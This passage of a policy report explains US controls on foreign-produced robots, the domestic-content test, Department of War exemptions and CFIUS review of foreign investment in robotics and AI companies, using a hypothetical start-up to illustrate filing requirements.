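China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) retaliated on August 5. It announced tighter controls on exports of drones and key drone components to the United States, a national security investigation into imported office machines that print and copy, and countermeasures against several American organisations. The ministry gave a long list of grievances, including American restrictions on drones, routers and submarine cables and new forced-labour listings, so the robot rule was only one of several causes.

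The export controls support the American argument, because officials had warned that foreign suppliers might cut off parts during a political dispute. They also support the critics, since the American restrictions had helped to start this dispute. Barring finished robots doesn't remove foreign suppliers' leverage. Stieler told Demaitre that the important dependencies are further up the supply chain, in actuators, speed reducers, batteries, sensors and magnets. An American robot maker may have to keep buying many of these from China while it looks for other suppliers.

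### What the bar costs

Koetsier cites research by the robotics software company OpenMind suggesting that the price of a $50,000 robot could triple. He also cites a forecast by the market researcher IDC that American humanoid volumes could be 41% lower in 2027 and 58% lower in 2030, with more than $6 billion in lost revenue. These forecasts deserve some caution because the market is so young, but their direction is plausible. Stieler expects the measure to cut American start-ups and researchers off from future low-cost Chinese platforms before comparable Western ones exist.

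The Foundation for American Innovation considers fears of harm to research unfounded. An institution can import up to 4,000 units of a model for testing, evaluation or product development, far more than most laboratories could want. The FCC has proposed cutting the allowance to 40, which the Foundation also calls defensible. Forty robots are still plenty for a university group but may be too few for a company training a control model on a fleet.

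Supporters hope that a protected market will produce an American rival to Unitree. Stieler cites consumer drones as a warning, because the United States still has no competitive mass-market producer after years of restrictions on the Chinese maker DJI. The American company Skydio left the consumer market in 2023. Brad Porter, who runs the robot maker Cobot, called the listing a "sensible first step" but told Koetsier that "protection and leadership are different things".

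### Why older models stay on sale

Shops may still sell foreign-produced robots authorized before the listing, which is strange if such robots pose an unacceptable risk. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, these models include the Unitree G1, the humanoid that researchers use most. The FCC also let people keep using the robots they already own.

Part of the explanation is legal, because a listing blocks new authorizations but doesn't cancel old ones. The approach also has a practical defence. Few foreign humanoid robots are in use in America so far, and blocking new ones is much cheaper than removing them later. This argument is weaker for robot vacuums, which are already in many homes.

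The compromise is awkward for software updates. Sidley notes that the FCC's ordinary rules would have barred even security patches for robots authorized before the listing. On the day of the listing, the FCC waived those rules until at least January 1, 2029, for software and firmware updates that protect consumers. The waiver allows known flaws to be fixed in robots that people still use, but it also lets the foreign manufacturers whom officials distrust keep sending new software to those robots. The FCC probably chose the smaller risk, since criminals and amateur hackers can exploit an unpatched flaw as easily as a foreign government can.

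*Covered List Roundup* reports that in October the FCC granted the first waiver for hardware changes to an already authorized robot.

### An American robot with foreign software

Suppose Fernhill replaces its imported actuators with American ones and raises the domestic share of its component cost to 75%. The robot now meets the domestic test. To save money, Fernhill also stops developing its own control model and licenses one from a foreign company that sends a new version to every robot each month.

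Fernhill would not need an exemption, because the listing does not depend on where software comes from, and it has become much less dependent on foreign parts. Yet the foreign licensor's software now handles the camera images, and its updates determine how the robot moves. The licensor could copy warehouse maps, withhold a repair or alter the robot's behaviour. If Fernhill sends customer data back to the licensor to improve the model, some know-how also goes abroad.

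The listing bars a robot built in Japan from Japanese parts, even if engineers in Ohio wrote its software and host it on their own servers, unless the Department of War grants an exemption. Judged by the officials' own account of how spying and takeover happen, this robot could well be the safer of the two.

There are still arguments for judging robots by their hardware. An accountant can check a motor's cost and origin, but a program that borrows code from five countries may have no clear origin. A hostile manufacturer can hide things in a circuit board that changing the software won't remove. Fernhill could also replace its licensed control model in a few months, while building a new actuator factory might take years.

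If software is easy to replace, it should also be easy to regulate early. The Commerce Department did this with connected cars, where its restrictions on software linked to China or Russia begin with model year 2027, three years before those on connectivity hardware. Officials also treat foreign development as a risk in routers. The router listing of March 2026 covers a router if any major stage of production took place abroad, and Sidley notes that those stages include design and development. For robots, the Department of War asks where the onboard software came from only when a maker applies for an exemption. Officials therefore consider a robot's foreign software only if its hardware is also foreign.

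They could close this gap through the existing Covered List. The version published with the FCC notice already includes security software from the Russian company Kaspersky, so a future determination could presumably name suppliers of robot software.

The CFIUS method would handle the case more sensibly, at least in principle. Under it, a licensor in Canada with a long record of honest dealing would pose little threat, while one that answered to a hostile government would pose a serious threat, even if both had the same access to Fernhill's robots. But a software licence is not normally an investment, so CFIUS would have no deal to review. The Commerce Department can examine individual technology transactions that involve foreign adversaries, as it did with Kaspersky in 2024, but Fernhill would have no general duty to report the licence, so officials would have to find out about it some other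 way.

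## What agencies ask about owners and investors

CFIUS can review the foreign investment in Fernhill, but not Fernhill's purchase of software from a foreign supplier. The committee has to find out who supplied the money, what the investor will be able to see and influence, and what Fernhill makes. Fernhill and the investor provide most of this information and must certify what they file.

### When a robotics or AI company must file

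Torres Trade Law's *CFIUS Mandatory Filing Guide* explains that a CFIUS filing is compulsory, with limited exceptions, when a foreign government holds at least 49% of the votes in an investor and that investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive American business. A fund buying 10% of Fernhill would not meet this test, even if a foreign government owned the whole fund.

Robotics and AI companies are more likely to have to file because sending their technology to the investor would require an export licence. This test, set out in the regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, applies even if the company never plans to send the investor anything. The parties must also ignore most exceptions that would let them ship without a licence.

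The parties must also apply the export licence test to some of the investor's owners. In one official example, a company from country F buys an American manufacturer whose technology can be exported to country F without a licence. A national of country G owns 25% of the buyer's voting shares, and exporting the technology to country G requires a licence, so the parties must file.

Fernhill could be in the same position as that manufacturer if the state-owned robot maker behind its investor had enough votes in the fund. Many backers of venture funds are limited partners, who supply money but don't run the fund. In another official example, a limited partner gets access to a company's non-public technical information. The parties must file for that partner's indirect investment, even though the fund's own investment is exempt. A backer who only wants a return is therefore less likely to trigger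 a filing than one who also wants technical information.

Another of the regulation's examples is out of date. Its outcome still depends on whether the company makes its technology for certain listed industries, a test that the operative text no longer contains. A founder who relied on this example could wrongly conclude that no filing was due.

When an American filing is compulsory, the parties must submit it at least 30 days before they complete the deal. A full review can take longer, so the regulation appears to let them close before the review ends, at the risk of having to undo the deal later. White & Case's *UK FDI* explains that British law makes parties to a compulsory filing wait for clearance before they close.

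### A declaration or a full notice

Parties may file with CFIUS using either a short form, called a declaration, or a full notice, including when filing is mandatory. The table draws on CFIUS's *Filing Guidance* and the fee scale in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Voluntary Notice Filing Instructions (Part 800)*.

| | Declaration | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Basic information, generally no more than five pages | Detailed descriptions, with agreements, accounts and personal details |
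| Time CFIUS has | 30 days | 45 days, and up to 45 more if it investigates |
| Time parties have to answer a question | Two business days | Three business days |
| Fee | None | From nothing to $300,000, depending on the deal's value |
| Cleared, 2022 to 2024 | 70% | 95%, including 13% with conditions |

Declarations are less risky than their clearance rates make them look. When CFIUS didn't clear a declaration, it usually asked for a full notice. In 7% of cases it told the parties that it could not reach a conclusion from the short form. Those parties may still close the deal, but without the protection from later review that clearance brings.

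Fernhill would probably be better off filing a notice than a declaration, which is the short form. CFIUS suggests declarations for deals that are less likely to present security concerns, and a state-owned competitor behind the fund is an obvious concern. Officials would probably respond to a declaration by asking for a notice, and Fernhill would have lost a month. If the investment were worth $20 million, the fee for a notice would be $7,500.

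### Who is behind the investor

CFIUS asks for the whole ownership chain. It says in its published FAQ that it does not treat a shell company as the real party to a deal. So if the fund set up a new company to hold its Fernhill shares, the notice should identify the fund or whoever is behind it.

The parties show the ownership chain in charts, which should give each company's place of incorporation and main place of business, and each individual's nationality. For private companies, the charts should label economic and voting interests and show that they total 100%. The two kinds of interest can differ, because an investor can be entitled to a third of the profits without having a vote, or hold the deciding vote after investing very little. A notice must also include personal identifying details for the foreign buyer's directors and officers, and for any individual who owns 5% or more of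 the buyer.

A chart might still show little about a backer that only supplies money, so CFIUS may ask where each limited partner is organized, who owns it and what rights its contract gives it. The regulations don't currently require this information at the outset, but CFIUS encourages parties to provide it early.

CFIUS also often asks how the deal began, who first contacted whom, and what was in the slides the company showed the investor. The answers could help analysts judge the investor's intent. For example, a fund that joined an ordinary funding round looks different from one that approached Fernhill uninvited, shortly after the fund's backer had tried and failed to build a similar robot.

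### What the investor will receive

A board seat gives an investor a vote and, usually, regular company papers. The investor may also have negotiated rights that don't appear in the main contract. For example, a side letter promising the investor a quarterly demonstration of the company's unreleased software could matter more to a reviewer than the board seat.

A notice to CFIUS must include complete copies of partnership, integration and side agreements relating to the transaction. CFIUS lists missing side letters among the common causes of delay. For minority investments, CFIUS also finds it helpful to compare the American company's governance documents from before and after the deal, since these show what the new shareholder can veto or inspect. If the foreign investor's documents refer to a foreign statute, CFIUS may ask what that law requires.

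The parties should also explain why they want the deal. CFIUS finds it useful to know whether they already buy from each other and whether they plan to work together afterwards. An investment would look less passive if the fund's backer also planned to supply Fernhill's actuators.

### What the company makes, and for whom

Notices are often incomplete because the parties describe their business vaguely. CFIUS wants a clear account of each product and service, and the address or coordinates of every property the company has in the United States. It uses the locations to consider whether the business operates near a military base or another sensitive site.

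**Export classification.** A company filing a declaration must say whether it makes critical technology, describe each item, and give the item's export control classification number, which identifies the controls on it. CFIUS also welcomes a note of which items are EAR99, meaning they are subject to US export rules but have no specific entry on the control list. Fernhill therefore has to classify its actuators, sensors and control software before it can complete the form. Misclassifying them could also lead it to misjudge whether it must file at all.

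**Research.** CFIUS asks whether the company researches, develops or tests AI or autonomous systems, "even if those activities are pre-commercial or ancillary". It calls this helpful additional information, and often asks for it later if the parties leave it out. For a young AI company, this may be the most important question on the list, because its unreleased model can be worth more than everything it sells and wouldn't appear among its products.

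**Cybersecurity.** The company should say whether it develops or provides cyber systems, including control systems that monitor and direct physical functions. Fernhill's update server and the software that manages its robots seem to fit this description, though Fernhill probably thinks of itself as a robot company.

**Supply chains and government contracts.** CFIUS asks whether the company directly or indirectly supplies industries such as healthcare, semiconductors, aerospace and defence. The parties must also give details of certain government contracts and name an official whom CFIUS can contact. The U.S. Department of the Treasury asks that a notice list all classified contracts, including subcontracts, purchase orders and leases. Fernhill's contract with a warehouse that stores Navy parts would belong on that list if the contract included the government's standard security clause.

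CFIUS has become better able to question technical answers. In 2025 the Treasury set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to help investigate foreign investments, according to CFIUS's annual report for that year.

### Deadlines and follow-up questions

CFIUS encourages parties to submit a draft notice at least five business days before the formal one, so that officials can ask for anything missing. In 2025, it took an average of about five business days to comment on a draft. A 45-day review begins once CFIUS accepts the formal notice. CFIUS can then open a 45-day investigation, which the Treasury can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If the case goes to the President, the President has another 15 days to decide.

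The parties have three business days to answer a question from CFIUS, which is little time to find out who owns a limited partner overseas. According to CFIUS's overview of the process, they can ask for an extension, but CFIUS may reject their notice if they miss the deadline. Sullivan & Cromwell (2024) describe a rule change that also lets CFIUS subpoena information from the parties or other people whenever it considers this "appropriate", rather than "necessary" as before. The parties must certify everything they added after the original notice before CFIUS can clear the deal.

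CFIUS reviews can run past the legal time limits because parties can, with CFIUS's approval, withdraw a notice and file it again. Parties withdrew 61 of the 207 notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of those 61. In most of the withdrawals, CFIUS had told the parties that the deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's conditions. Government shutdowns also paused the time limits for more than 120 days in total.

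The Treasury launched a pilot programme in 2025 to collect detailed information from known investors before they have a deal to file. This should help funds that invest often, but does little for a start-up whose investor is new to the committee.

In Britain, the Investment Security Unit took an average of 11 working days to accept a notification in the year to March 2026, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). CFIUS took an average of about 3.5 business days to accept a formal notice in 2025.

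### How often reviewers intervene

The British figures come from three summaries of the government's annual report: Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) and Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). The American figures come from CFIUS.

| | United States, 2025 | United Kingdom, April 2025 to March 2026 |
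|---|---|---|
| Filings | 347 (207 notices and 140 declarations) | 1,324 |
| In-depth reviews | 114 investigations | 60 call-ins |
| Deals allowed on conditions | 15 | 8 |
| Deals prohibited | 2 | 1 |

Britain receives almost four times as many filings as the United States, mainly because it requires notification of so many acquisitions in sensitive areas. Of its 1,324 notifications, 1,135 were compulsory, 147 were voluntary, and 42 were requests for retrospective approval. In the United States, the parties said only 51 of the 140 declarations were compulsory.

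Most British notifications lead to nothing further. Bristows' *NSIA Report No 5* says the government reviewed 1,220 notified acquisitions and called in 54 (4.4%), along with six that nobody had notified. Final orders, which impose conditions on a deal or prohibit it, fell from 17 to nine. Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act* puts government intervention at around 4% of filings, but that appears to be the call-in rate, since nine final orders would be only about 0.7% of notified acquisitions.

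CFIUS investigates a much larger share of the notices it receives. This doesn't necessarily make it stricter, because American companies can use the short form for easier cases and don't have to file many others.

Readers can learn little about robotics or AI from either country's headline figures. CFIUS sorts companies by standard industry codes, none of which isolates either field. A maker of humanoid robots might appear under machinery, which accounted for 11 notices in 2025, or under computers and electronics, which accounted for 33. An AI company might be among the 20 in computer systems design or the 12 in scientific research. The broader count of cases involving companies with critical technology is more useful. There were 166 in 2025, almost half the total.

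Only eight of those 166 cases involved Chinese investors, compared with 20 for Japan and 16 for France. CFIUS therefore spends much of its time examining technology investments from friendly countries. Chinese investors filed the most notices overall, 33, but that total counts a deal again each time its notice is refiled. When CFIUS counted each deal once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada ranked ahead of China.

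In Britain, defence accounted for 58% of notifications and 47% of call-ins, according to Knights' *The NSIA Annual Report*. The other leading areas were military and dual-use goods, and critical suppliers to government. One company can belong to several areas, so a maker of military robots might count in both the defence and robotics figures.

### Conditions, and what happens when companies break them

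CFIUS can make clearance depend on an agreement that limits what the investor learns or controls. In 2025 it required companies to separate computer networks, keep certain facilities in the United States, and get approval before foreign nationals visited. Some had to appoint a security officer or a director approved by the government. For Fernhill, the most useful condition might be a limit on the technical information it can share with the fund, because this would also keep the information from the fund's backer.

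British conditions are similar and, according to Katten, include information-security controls and restrictions on transferring intellectual property or data. The British government must publish a notice when it makes a final order, whereas CFIUS does not confirm or deny that it is reviewing a deal.

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions. Its agencies reported 40 site visits during the year, roughly one for every six agreements or conditions. To check compliance, they also rely on company reports, outside auditors and security staff inside the companies.

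Shareholders can undo such an arrangement. One company had promised to have a security director and a board committee responsible for government security. Its majority shareholders then had every independent director removed, which left the security post empty and the committee defunct. In 2024 the company paid an $8.5 million penalty to settle the case, according to CFIUS's enforcement record.

In another case that year, a foreign buyer was supposed to keep certain sensitive assets in a protected subsidiary. The parties failed to ensure that the assets moved there when the deal closed, so the buyer could have gained access to them. The buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary, and the parties accepted an $18 million penalty, part of which CFIUS could waive if they completed the sale and took other corrective steps. CFIUS has not named the companies in either case.

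### False statements and missing filings

CFIUS raised its maximum penalties on December 26, 2024. A material misstatement, omission or false certification can now cost up to $5 million, twenty times the previous limit, according to Crowell & Moring's *CFIUS Finalizes Regulations to Increase Penalties, Expand Subpoena Authority, and Enhance Enforcement*. The maximum for failing to make a mandatory filing is $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

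In 2024, CFIUS fined a foreign buyer $1.25 million for five material misstatements, including forged documents and signatures. The buyer had misrepresented where the money for the deal came from and then made further false statements during the review. CFIUS rejected the filing, and the parties abandoned the deal. The fine was the most the regulations then allowed, at $250,000 per misstatement, but the maximum for five misstatements is now $25 million.

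Honest mistakes can have much milder consequences. CFIUS has sent a warning letter instead of a fine to a first-time offender that filed a mandatory declaration late and caused no harm to national security. In 2025, it formally determined that parties had broken the mandatory filing rules in two cases.

CFIUS looks for unreported deals using public tips, press reports, commercial databases and classified intelligence. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, looked into 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. Many of the thousands probably fell outside its remit or posed no serious risk. But a small investment in an obscure robotics start-up could easily escape notice, especially if neither side announced it.

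## What agencies ask about parts, software and manufacture

CFIUS reviews a robot company when a foreign investor buys a stake in it. When a company wants to sell a new foreign-produced robot in the United States, the Department of War asks for much of the same ownership information and also asks about the robot's parts, software and factories. Before applying, the company has to work out whether its robot counts as foreign-produced.

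### The domestic-content test

The FCC listing uses a test from the US government's rules for its own purchases. Under the procurement regulation *25.101 General*, a manufactured product generally counts as domestic if it is made in the United States and domestic components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% for items delivered from 2029.

Suppose a company assembles a robot in Ohio from $10,000 of components, of which $6,000 are domestic. The foreign parts include a $700 battery and $900 of sensors.

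| What the company does | Domestic components | Share | Through 2028 | From 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6,000 | 60% | Foreign-produced | Foreign-produced |
| Buys the battery from a US factory | $6,700 | 67% | Domestic | Foreign-produced |
| Buys the battery and the sensors from US factories | $7,600 | 76% | Domestic | Domestic |

The table uses the same price for an American part as for its foreign equivalent. If the American battery cost $1,000 instead of $700, domestic components would come to $7,000 out of $10,300, so the higher price alone would raise the company's domestic share from 67% to about 68%.

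Poor records can also change the result because, according to Morgan Lewis, components of unknown origin generally count as foreign. If the company with the 67% robot had counted $300 of wiring as American but could not show where it came from, the robot's American share would drop to 64% and it would count as foreign-produced.

The *FAR Buy American Act Final Rule Prepublication* raised the domestic content threshold from 55% to 60%, then to 65% in 2024 and 75% in 2029. It is unclear how a threshold based on delivery dates applies to an FCC authorization, which covers a model rather than a shipment. A maker certifies that a model isn't covered when it applies for authorization, so a robot with 67% domestic content authorized in 2028 could probably stay on sale in 2029, though its successor would need to reach 75%.

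Fernhill's imported actuators account for 40% of its component cost. For every $10,000 it spends on components, it would have to shift more than $500 of its actuator spending to American factories to pass now, and more than $1,500 to pass in 2029. Small companies like Fernhill have to meet the same percentage as large ones.

The test covers only parts that go directly into the finished robot. An actuator built in Michigan can therefore count as domestic even if its magnets came from China, so a robot that passes by a wide margin may still depend on Chinese magnets.

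### Off-the-shelf goods

The government has waived the content test for commercially available off-the-shelf items, which are, broadly, commercial products that sell in substantial quantities and that the government can buy in the same form as everyone else. These items must still be made in the United States, but their parts can come from anywhere. Read literally, the waiver would let a company assemble a popular robot vacuum in Texas entirely from Chinese parts and treat it as domestic.

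Morgan Lewis treats the waiver as part of the standard that the FCC listing adopted. But the regulation waives the test for "acquisitions of COTS items", and the FCC isn't acquiring anything when it authorizes a robot. A new model also needs that authorization before it can go on sale in the United States, so it can't already have sold there in substantial quantities. The maker might answer that the new model is only a minor variant of one that already sells well.

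A company that relies on the waiver takes a legal risk because, as Sidley points out, a maker certifying that its robot is not covered equipment now also certifies a conclusion about procurement law. Fernhill would be unwise to claim the waiver for a humanoid that nobody has bought yet.

The waiver does not cover products made wholly or mainly of iron or steel. In those products, foreign iron and steel must account for less than 5% of component cost. This exception should rarely affect robots, since most of their cost is in motors, electronics and batteries.

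### A single forbidden chip

A robot can pass the cost test and still be refused because of one component. FCC rules that took effect on October 13, 2026, bar some devices containing "logic-bearing components" from companies on the Covered List, wherever the device was made. According to *Covered List Roundup*, the FCC then blocked two products because they contained components from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary.

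The rule applies only if the component's manufacturer could not itself get authorization for the finished product. It clearly covers telecommunications equipment with a Huawei chip. It is less clear whether it covers a warehouse robot with the same chip, because that may depend on whether the robot also counts as telecommunications equipment. Robot and equipment makers have no central list of the companies whose components they must avoid, so they have to trace who owns their chip suppliers.

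This rule depends on who the supplier is, while the content test depends on cost and place of manufacture. A two-dollar chip hardly affects a robot's share of domestic content, but it could matter a great deal to someone trying to break into the robot.

### The application for Conditional Approval

The maker of a foreign-produced robot can ask the Department of War for a Conditional Approval. Morgan Lewis and Steptoe give largely matching lists of what the application must contain.

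**Owners and managers.** The applicant must give its legal name, place of incorporation and main place of business, and list its parents, subsidiaries, affiliates and joint ventures. It must also name every beneficial owner with at least 5% of the equity, and give the nationality and country of residence of each director and senior executive.

The applicant must also disclose any ownership, control, influence, financing or material support by a foreign government. This includes arrangements that let foreign persons or governments influence the applicant's decisions or access its technology. Suppose the fund investing in Fernhill takes a 10% stake, and the state-owned robot maker supplied 30% of the fund's money. The robot maker's indirect share of Fernhill is about 3%, below the threshold for owners, but Fernhill should still report it as foreign government financing.

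**Parts and suppliers.** The Department asks for a detailed bill of materials and the country of origin of every component. It also asks where the company manufactures, assembles and tests the robot, why the company doesn't make the robot in the United States, why it chose the foreign country and whether it has alternatives.

The applicant must measure how much its supply depends on each country, both by value and by production volume. The two figures may differ, because one country might supply a few expensive actuators and another hundreds of cheap connectors. The applicant must also identify single points of failure, such as a part with only one supplier, and explain what it would do if that supplier became unavailable.

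This last question can reveal risks that the cost test misses. The $20 position sensor in the knee joint of Fernhill's robot barely affects the domestic share, but if only one factory in the world makes it, Fernhill can't build the robot without that factory.

Applicants must state the country of origin of the robot's design, onboard software and firmware, who owns the intellectual property, and who is responsible for software updates. As Sidley explains, foreign design doesn't make a robot foreign-produced, but the Department can consider it once a maker applies.

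The question about updates is the most useful for judging the risk of remote takeover. The question about origin is harder to answer for a control model. Fernhill's British engineers, for example, might take an open model published in Japan, train it further on servers in Virginia and add data from warehouses in Poland. A careful applicant would describe all of this instead of naming one country.

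Every applicant must submit a detailed, dated plan to establish or expand manufacturing in the United States. The plan must describe the applicant's existing American factories and headcount, and the percentage of components it assembles there. It must also set out planned spending and financing over the next one to five years, with milestones, the number of people the applicant will hire and the square footage it will add.

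Fernhill already assembles its robot in America, so its plan would mostly cover actuators. The company might commit to signing a contract with an American factory by June 2027 and buying half its actuators there by the end of 2028. A company that builds its whole robot in Sweden would have to promise much more.

### What applicants do not have to submit

Neither Morgan Lewis nor Steptoe lists source code, model weights, training data or performance tests among the required items. The applicant must say where it tests the robot, but apparently doesn't have to give the results. The Department can ask for more information, so it might request any of these in a difficult case.

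This omission is striking because the listing counts model weights as part of a robot's software. The Department learns where the software came from and who maintains it, but doesn't routinely get the means to check what the software does.

Truthful answers to these questions might not have revealed the security problems that officials cited in July. The maker of the household robots with the 2026 flaw could have answered every question about its owners, suppliers and factories truthfully without revealing the flaw, and might not have known about it. For the Chinese quadruped with an apparent backdoor, the questions about firmware would have pointed reviewers to the company responsible, but they would still have needed to examine the firmware to find the backdoor.

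Developers have good reason to prefer the shorter list. A control model may be the most valuable thing Fernhill owns, and a copy of its weights held by a government office could also be stolen. A competitor could use a full bill of materials to estimate Fernhill's costs and approach its suppliers. Sidley advises companies to weigh these risks against the value of the American market before they apply.

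Asking for test results would be a reasonable compromise. An independent laboratory could try to break into the robot and report what it found. The Department would then learn more about the danger of a takeover without holding the code.

### Certification and penalties

The applicant sends a machine-readable PDF to the FCC, but the Department of War makes the decision. An authorized corporate officer must certify that the information is complete and accurate and that the company will promptly disclose any material change. If Fernhill won approval and later changed its actuator supplier or sold shares to another foreign fund, the safest course would be to report the change.

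A successful applicant must also name a person or office to carry out the manufacturing plan and report on it every quarter. The Department can use these reports to compare what the company promised with what it says it has done. Morgan Lewis and Steptoe don't mention routine factory inspections, so the Department may depend heavily on the company's own account.

If a company knowingly breaks the terms of its approval, or materially misrepresents information to the government, it loses the approval and cannot apply again. For a company that earns most of its money in America, this could be worse than a CFIUS fine. The outcome is less clear for a company that honestly misses a hiring target because a large customer cancelled an order. It may not have knowingly broken its terms, but the Department has wide discretion and its decisions are final.

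Applying doesn't suspend the ban, and the Department has not published a deadline for deciding. CFIUS, by contrast, must normally finish the first stage of a review within 45 days. A start-up could therefore have finished robots without knowing when, or whether, it will be able to sell them.

### The deadline of January 1, 2028

The Department must receive applications by January 1, 2028. Sidley says a company that misses this deadline can no longer get an individual exemption. Router makers face no such deadline, but their approvals normally last about 18 months.

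The deadline could shut out companies just above the current threshold. A company whose robot is 67% domestic doesn't need an approval in 2027, so it has no obvious reason to apply. When the threshold rises to 75% in 2029, its next model would count as foreign-produced if the domestic share stayed the same, but applications would have closed a year earlier. Unless officials reopened the process, the company would have to find more American parts or stop launching models in the United States.

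A company whose robot is still domestic might try to apply early as a precaution. But the process is for foreign-produced robots, and it isn't clear that the Department would consider the application.

### Approvals so far

The FCC (2026) announced the first approvals for robots on September 9, six weeks after the listing. They covered Husqvarna's 305v IQ, 310v IQ, 420v IQ and 440v IQ mowers. The notice doesn't explain how the Department reached its decision, so other applicants can learn little from it about what makes an application succeed.

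Husqvarna's approval has no listed end date, and neither do the approvals for drones. The drone approvals remain in force as long as each company keeps to its manufacturing plan and its product passes updated vetting. The FCC didn't state in its notice whether the same conditions apply to robots. By contrast, an approval for ASUS routers announced on the same day expires in March 2028.

The number of approved robot makers grew quickly. *US-Saugroboter-Bann* (Schock, 2026) reported 13 on October 31, citing another German smart-home site. Only one of them, the American start-up Matic, makes robot vacuums. The big Chinese vacuum brands, Roborock, Dreame and Ecovacs, were not on the list.

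Their absence doesn't prove the Department rejected them, because the list shows only successful applicants. Vacuum Wars noted in September that nobody knew whether these companies would apply. They might reasonably decide that a factory in America costs more than the market is worth, or that they have little chance of approval. Matic is on the list, which shows that American companies sometimes need an exemption too.

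Thirteen approvals in about three months suggest that the process is a realistic option for at least some makers. But nobody outside the government can work out the success rate, because the number of companies that applied isn't known.

### Intel's waiver

In October, Intel obtained a different kind of relief, a waiver that allows hardware changes to a robot that the FCC authorized before the listing. The waiver covers what TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* calls Intel's foreign-made factory robots.

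The FCC already let manufacturers update the software and firmware in such robots, but not change the hardware. This is a problem for a factory that expects to use the same model for years, because a supplier may stop making a sensor or circuit board and have to replace it with a slightly different one.

| | Conditional Approval | Intel's waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Department of War | FCC |
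| What it allows | New models of the approved robots | Hardware changes to a robot already authorized |
| Effect on the Covered List | Removes the robots from it | Leaves the robot on it |
| Duration | No end date shown for Husqvarna | One year |

Intel uses the robots but doesn't make them, so it could hardly have submitted a plan to move their production to the United States. According to Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, a producer, customer or trade association can seek a waiver. A waiver is therefore a better fit for a company that needs to keep its existing machines running.

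The waiver isn't a finding that the robots are safe. The FCC decided that a disruption to American chipmaking was the more pressing concern.

### Is it industrial policy?

Critics say the process uses national security to bring factories and jobs to America, and lawyers who advise companies on it describe it in similar terms. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) calls the FCC the leading instrument of "security-driven industrial policy" and says its listings are fast, flexible and hard to undo in court. Sidley says the section on American manufacturing is longer for robots than for routers because robot makers must also give figures for their hiring, factory space and investment.

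The best evidence for the charge is that every applicant needs a manufacturing plan, even though the FCC treats a Conditional Approval as a finding that the robot doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. A maker's promise to open a factory in North Carolina in 2029 doesn't make a robot that arrives from Sweden next month any harder to hack, and the plan seems unnecessary if the robot is already safe.

Power inverters are a similar case. In August, after a new determination by the Department of War, the FCC stopped treating inverters as foreign-produced if they qualify for a federal manufacturing tax credit, according to Crowell & Moring. Eligibility for the credit is some evidence of where a company manufactures, but very little evidence of whether an outsider could switch the inverter off.

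Supporters can answer that dependence on foreign factories is itself a security risk. *Robotic vacuums may soon be banned. Here's why* (2026) quotes the official warning that foreign entities could disrupt supply chains "at a time of their choosing". An American factory would reduce that risk but takes years to build, so it makes sense to let a company keep selling robots while it builds one.

This is also why the Department asks how many people a company will hire and how much floor space it will add, which seem to have little to do with security. A company can easily promise to move production and then do nothing. If it has to state these figures, the Department can use the quarterly reports to check whether it is following through.

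The supply argument is weaker for products from allied countries, which the listing treats like Chinese ones. Project DISCO, the blog of a technology trade association, makes this objection. It cites the association's estimate that the FCC's restrictions based on place of manufacture will cost American businesses and consumers about $4.4 billion over five years. The estimate covers more than robots, and the association's members have an interest in cheaper imports, but a narrower rule would almost certainly cost less.

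According to Steptoe, the Department will consider how risky the robot is, how resilient its supply chain is, and how committed the applicant is to building "trusted manufacturing capacity" in America. The Department has not published how much weight each factor carries. Suppose a German company offers a very secure robot but has only a modest plan for an American factory, while another company offers a carelessly programmed robot and plans to hire 500 people in Ohio. The Department's choice between them would reveal much about its priorities, but the public would learn only which company won.

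The critics are largely right about the method, since the process rewards companies for investing in America. The security concern is still real, because a country that can't build or repair its own robots is vulnerable. But officials also cited the risk of spying and remote takeover to justify the listing, and the application does much less to address those risks. A company could meet the Department's manufacturing demands and still sell a robot with a serious software flaw.

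### Robot bills in Congress

The narrower measures in Congress, the November 2025 bill on humanoids from suppliers to hostile militaries and the House's provision in the annual defence bill, depend on who made the robot. They would cover some federal purchases, which the FCC listing doesn't. Under the November bill, a federal agency could still buy a German humanoid, while the FCC listing prevents a private warehouse from buying new models of the same robot unless the Department of War exempts it. A Chinese humanoid from a military supplier would face both restrictions, but the bill would not affect a household that already owned one.

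More than one measure has used the name "GUARD Act." The one that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025 concerns AI chatbots and children, not robot imports. Anyone checking whether a "GUARD Act" affects a robot company can identify the bill by its sponsors and number.

The November bill would matter less to Fernhill than the FCC listing, because Fernhill doesn't supply a foreign military and sells mostly to private warehouses. Its imported actuators would not count against it under the bill's supplier test, but they determine whether it needs an exemption under the FCC's cost test.

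## What agencies ask about an AI model before release

The Department of War asks robot makers about owners, suppliers and factories, but it doesn't routinely ask for model weights or test results. Officials who review the most powerful AI models instead ask to use them to find out what they can do, and their published rules call for very little paperwork. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to submit a model for review before releasing it.

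### When reporting was compulsory

For about fifteen months, federal policy did require developers to report to the government. President Biden signed an executive order on October 30, 2023, published as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report on:

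- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from intruders;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued testing guidance, a company had to report any results from its own tests of whether its model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

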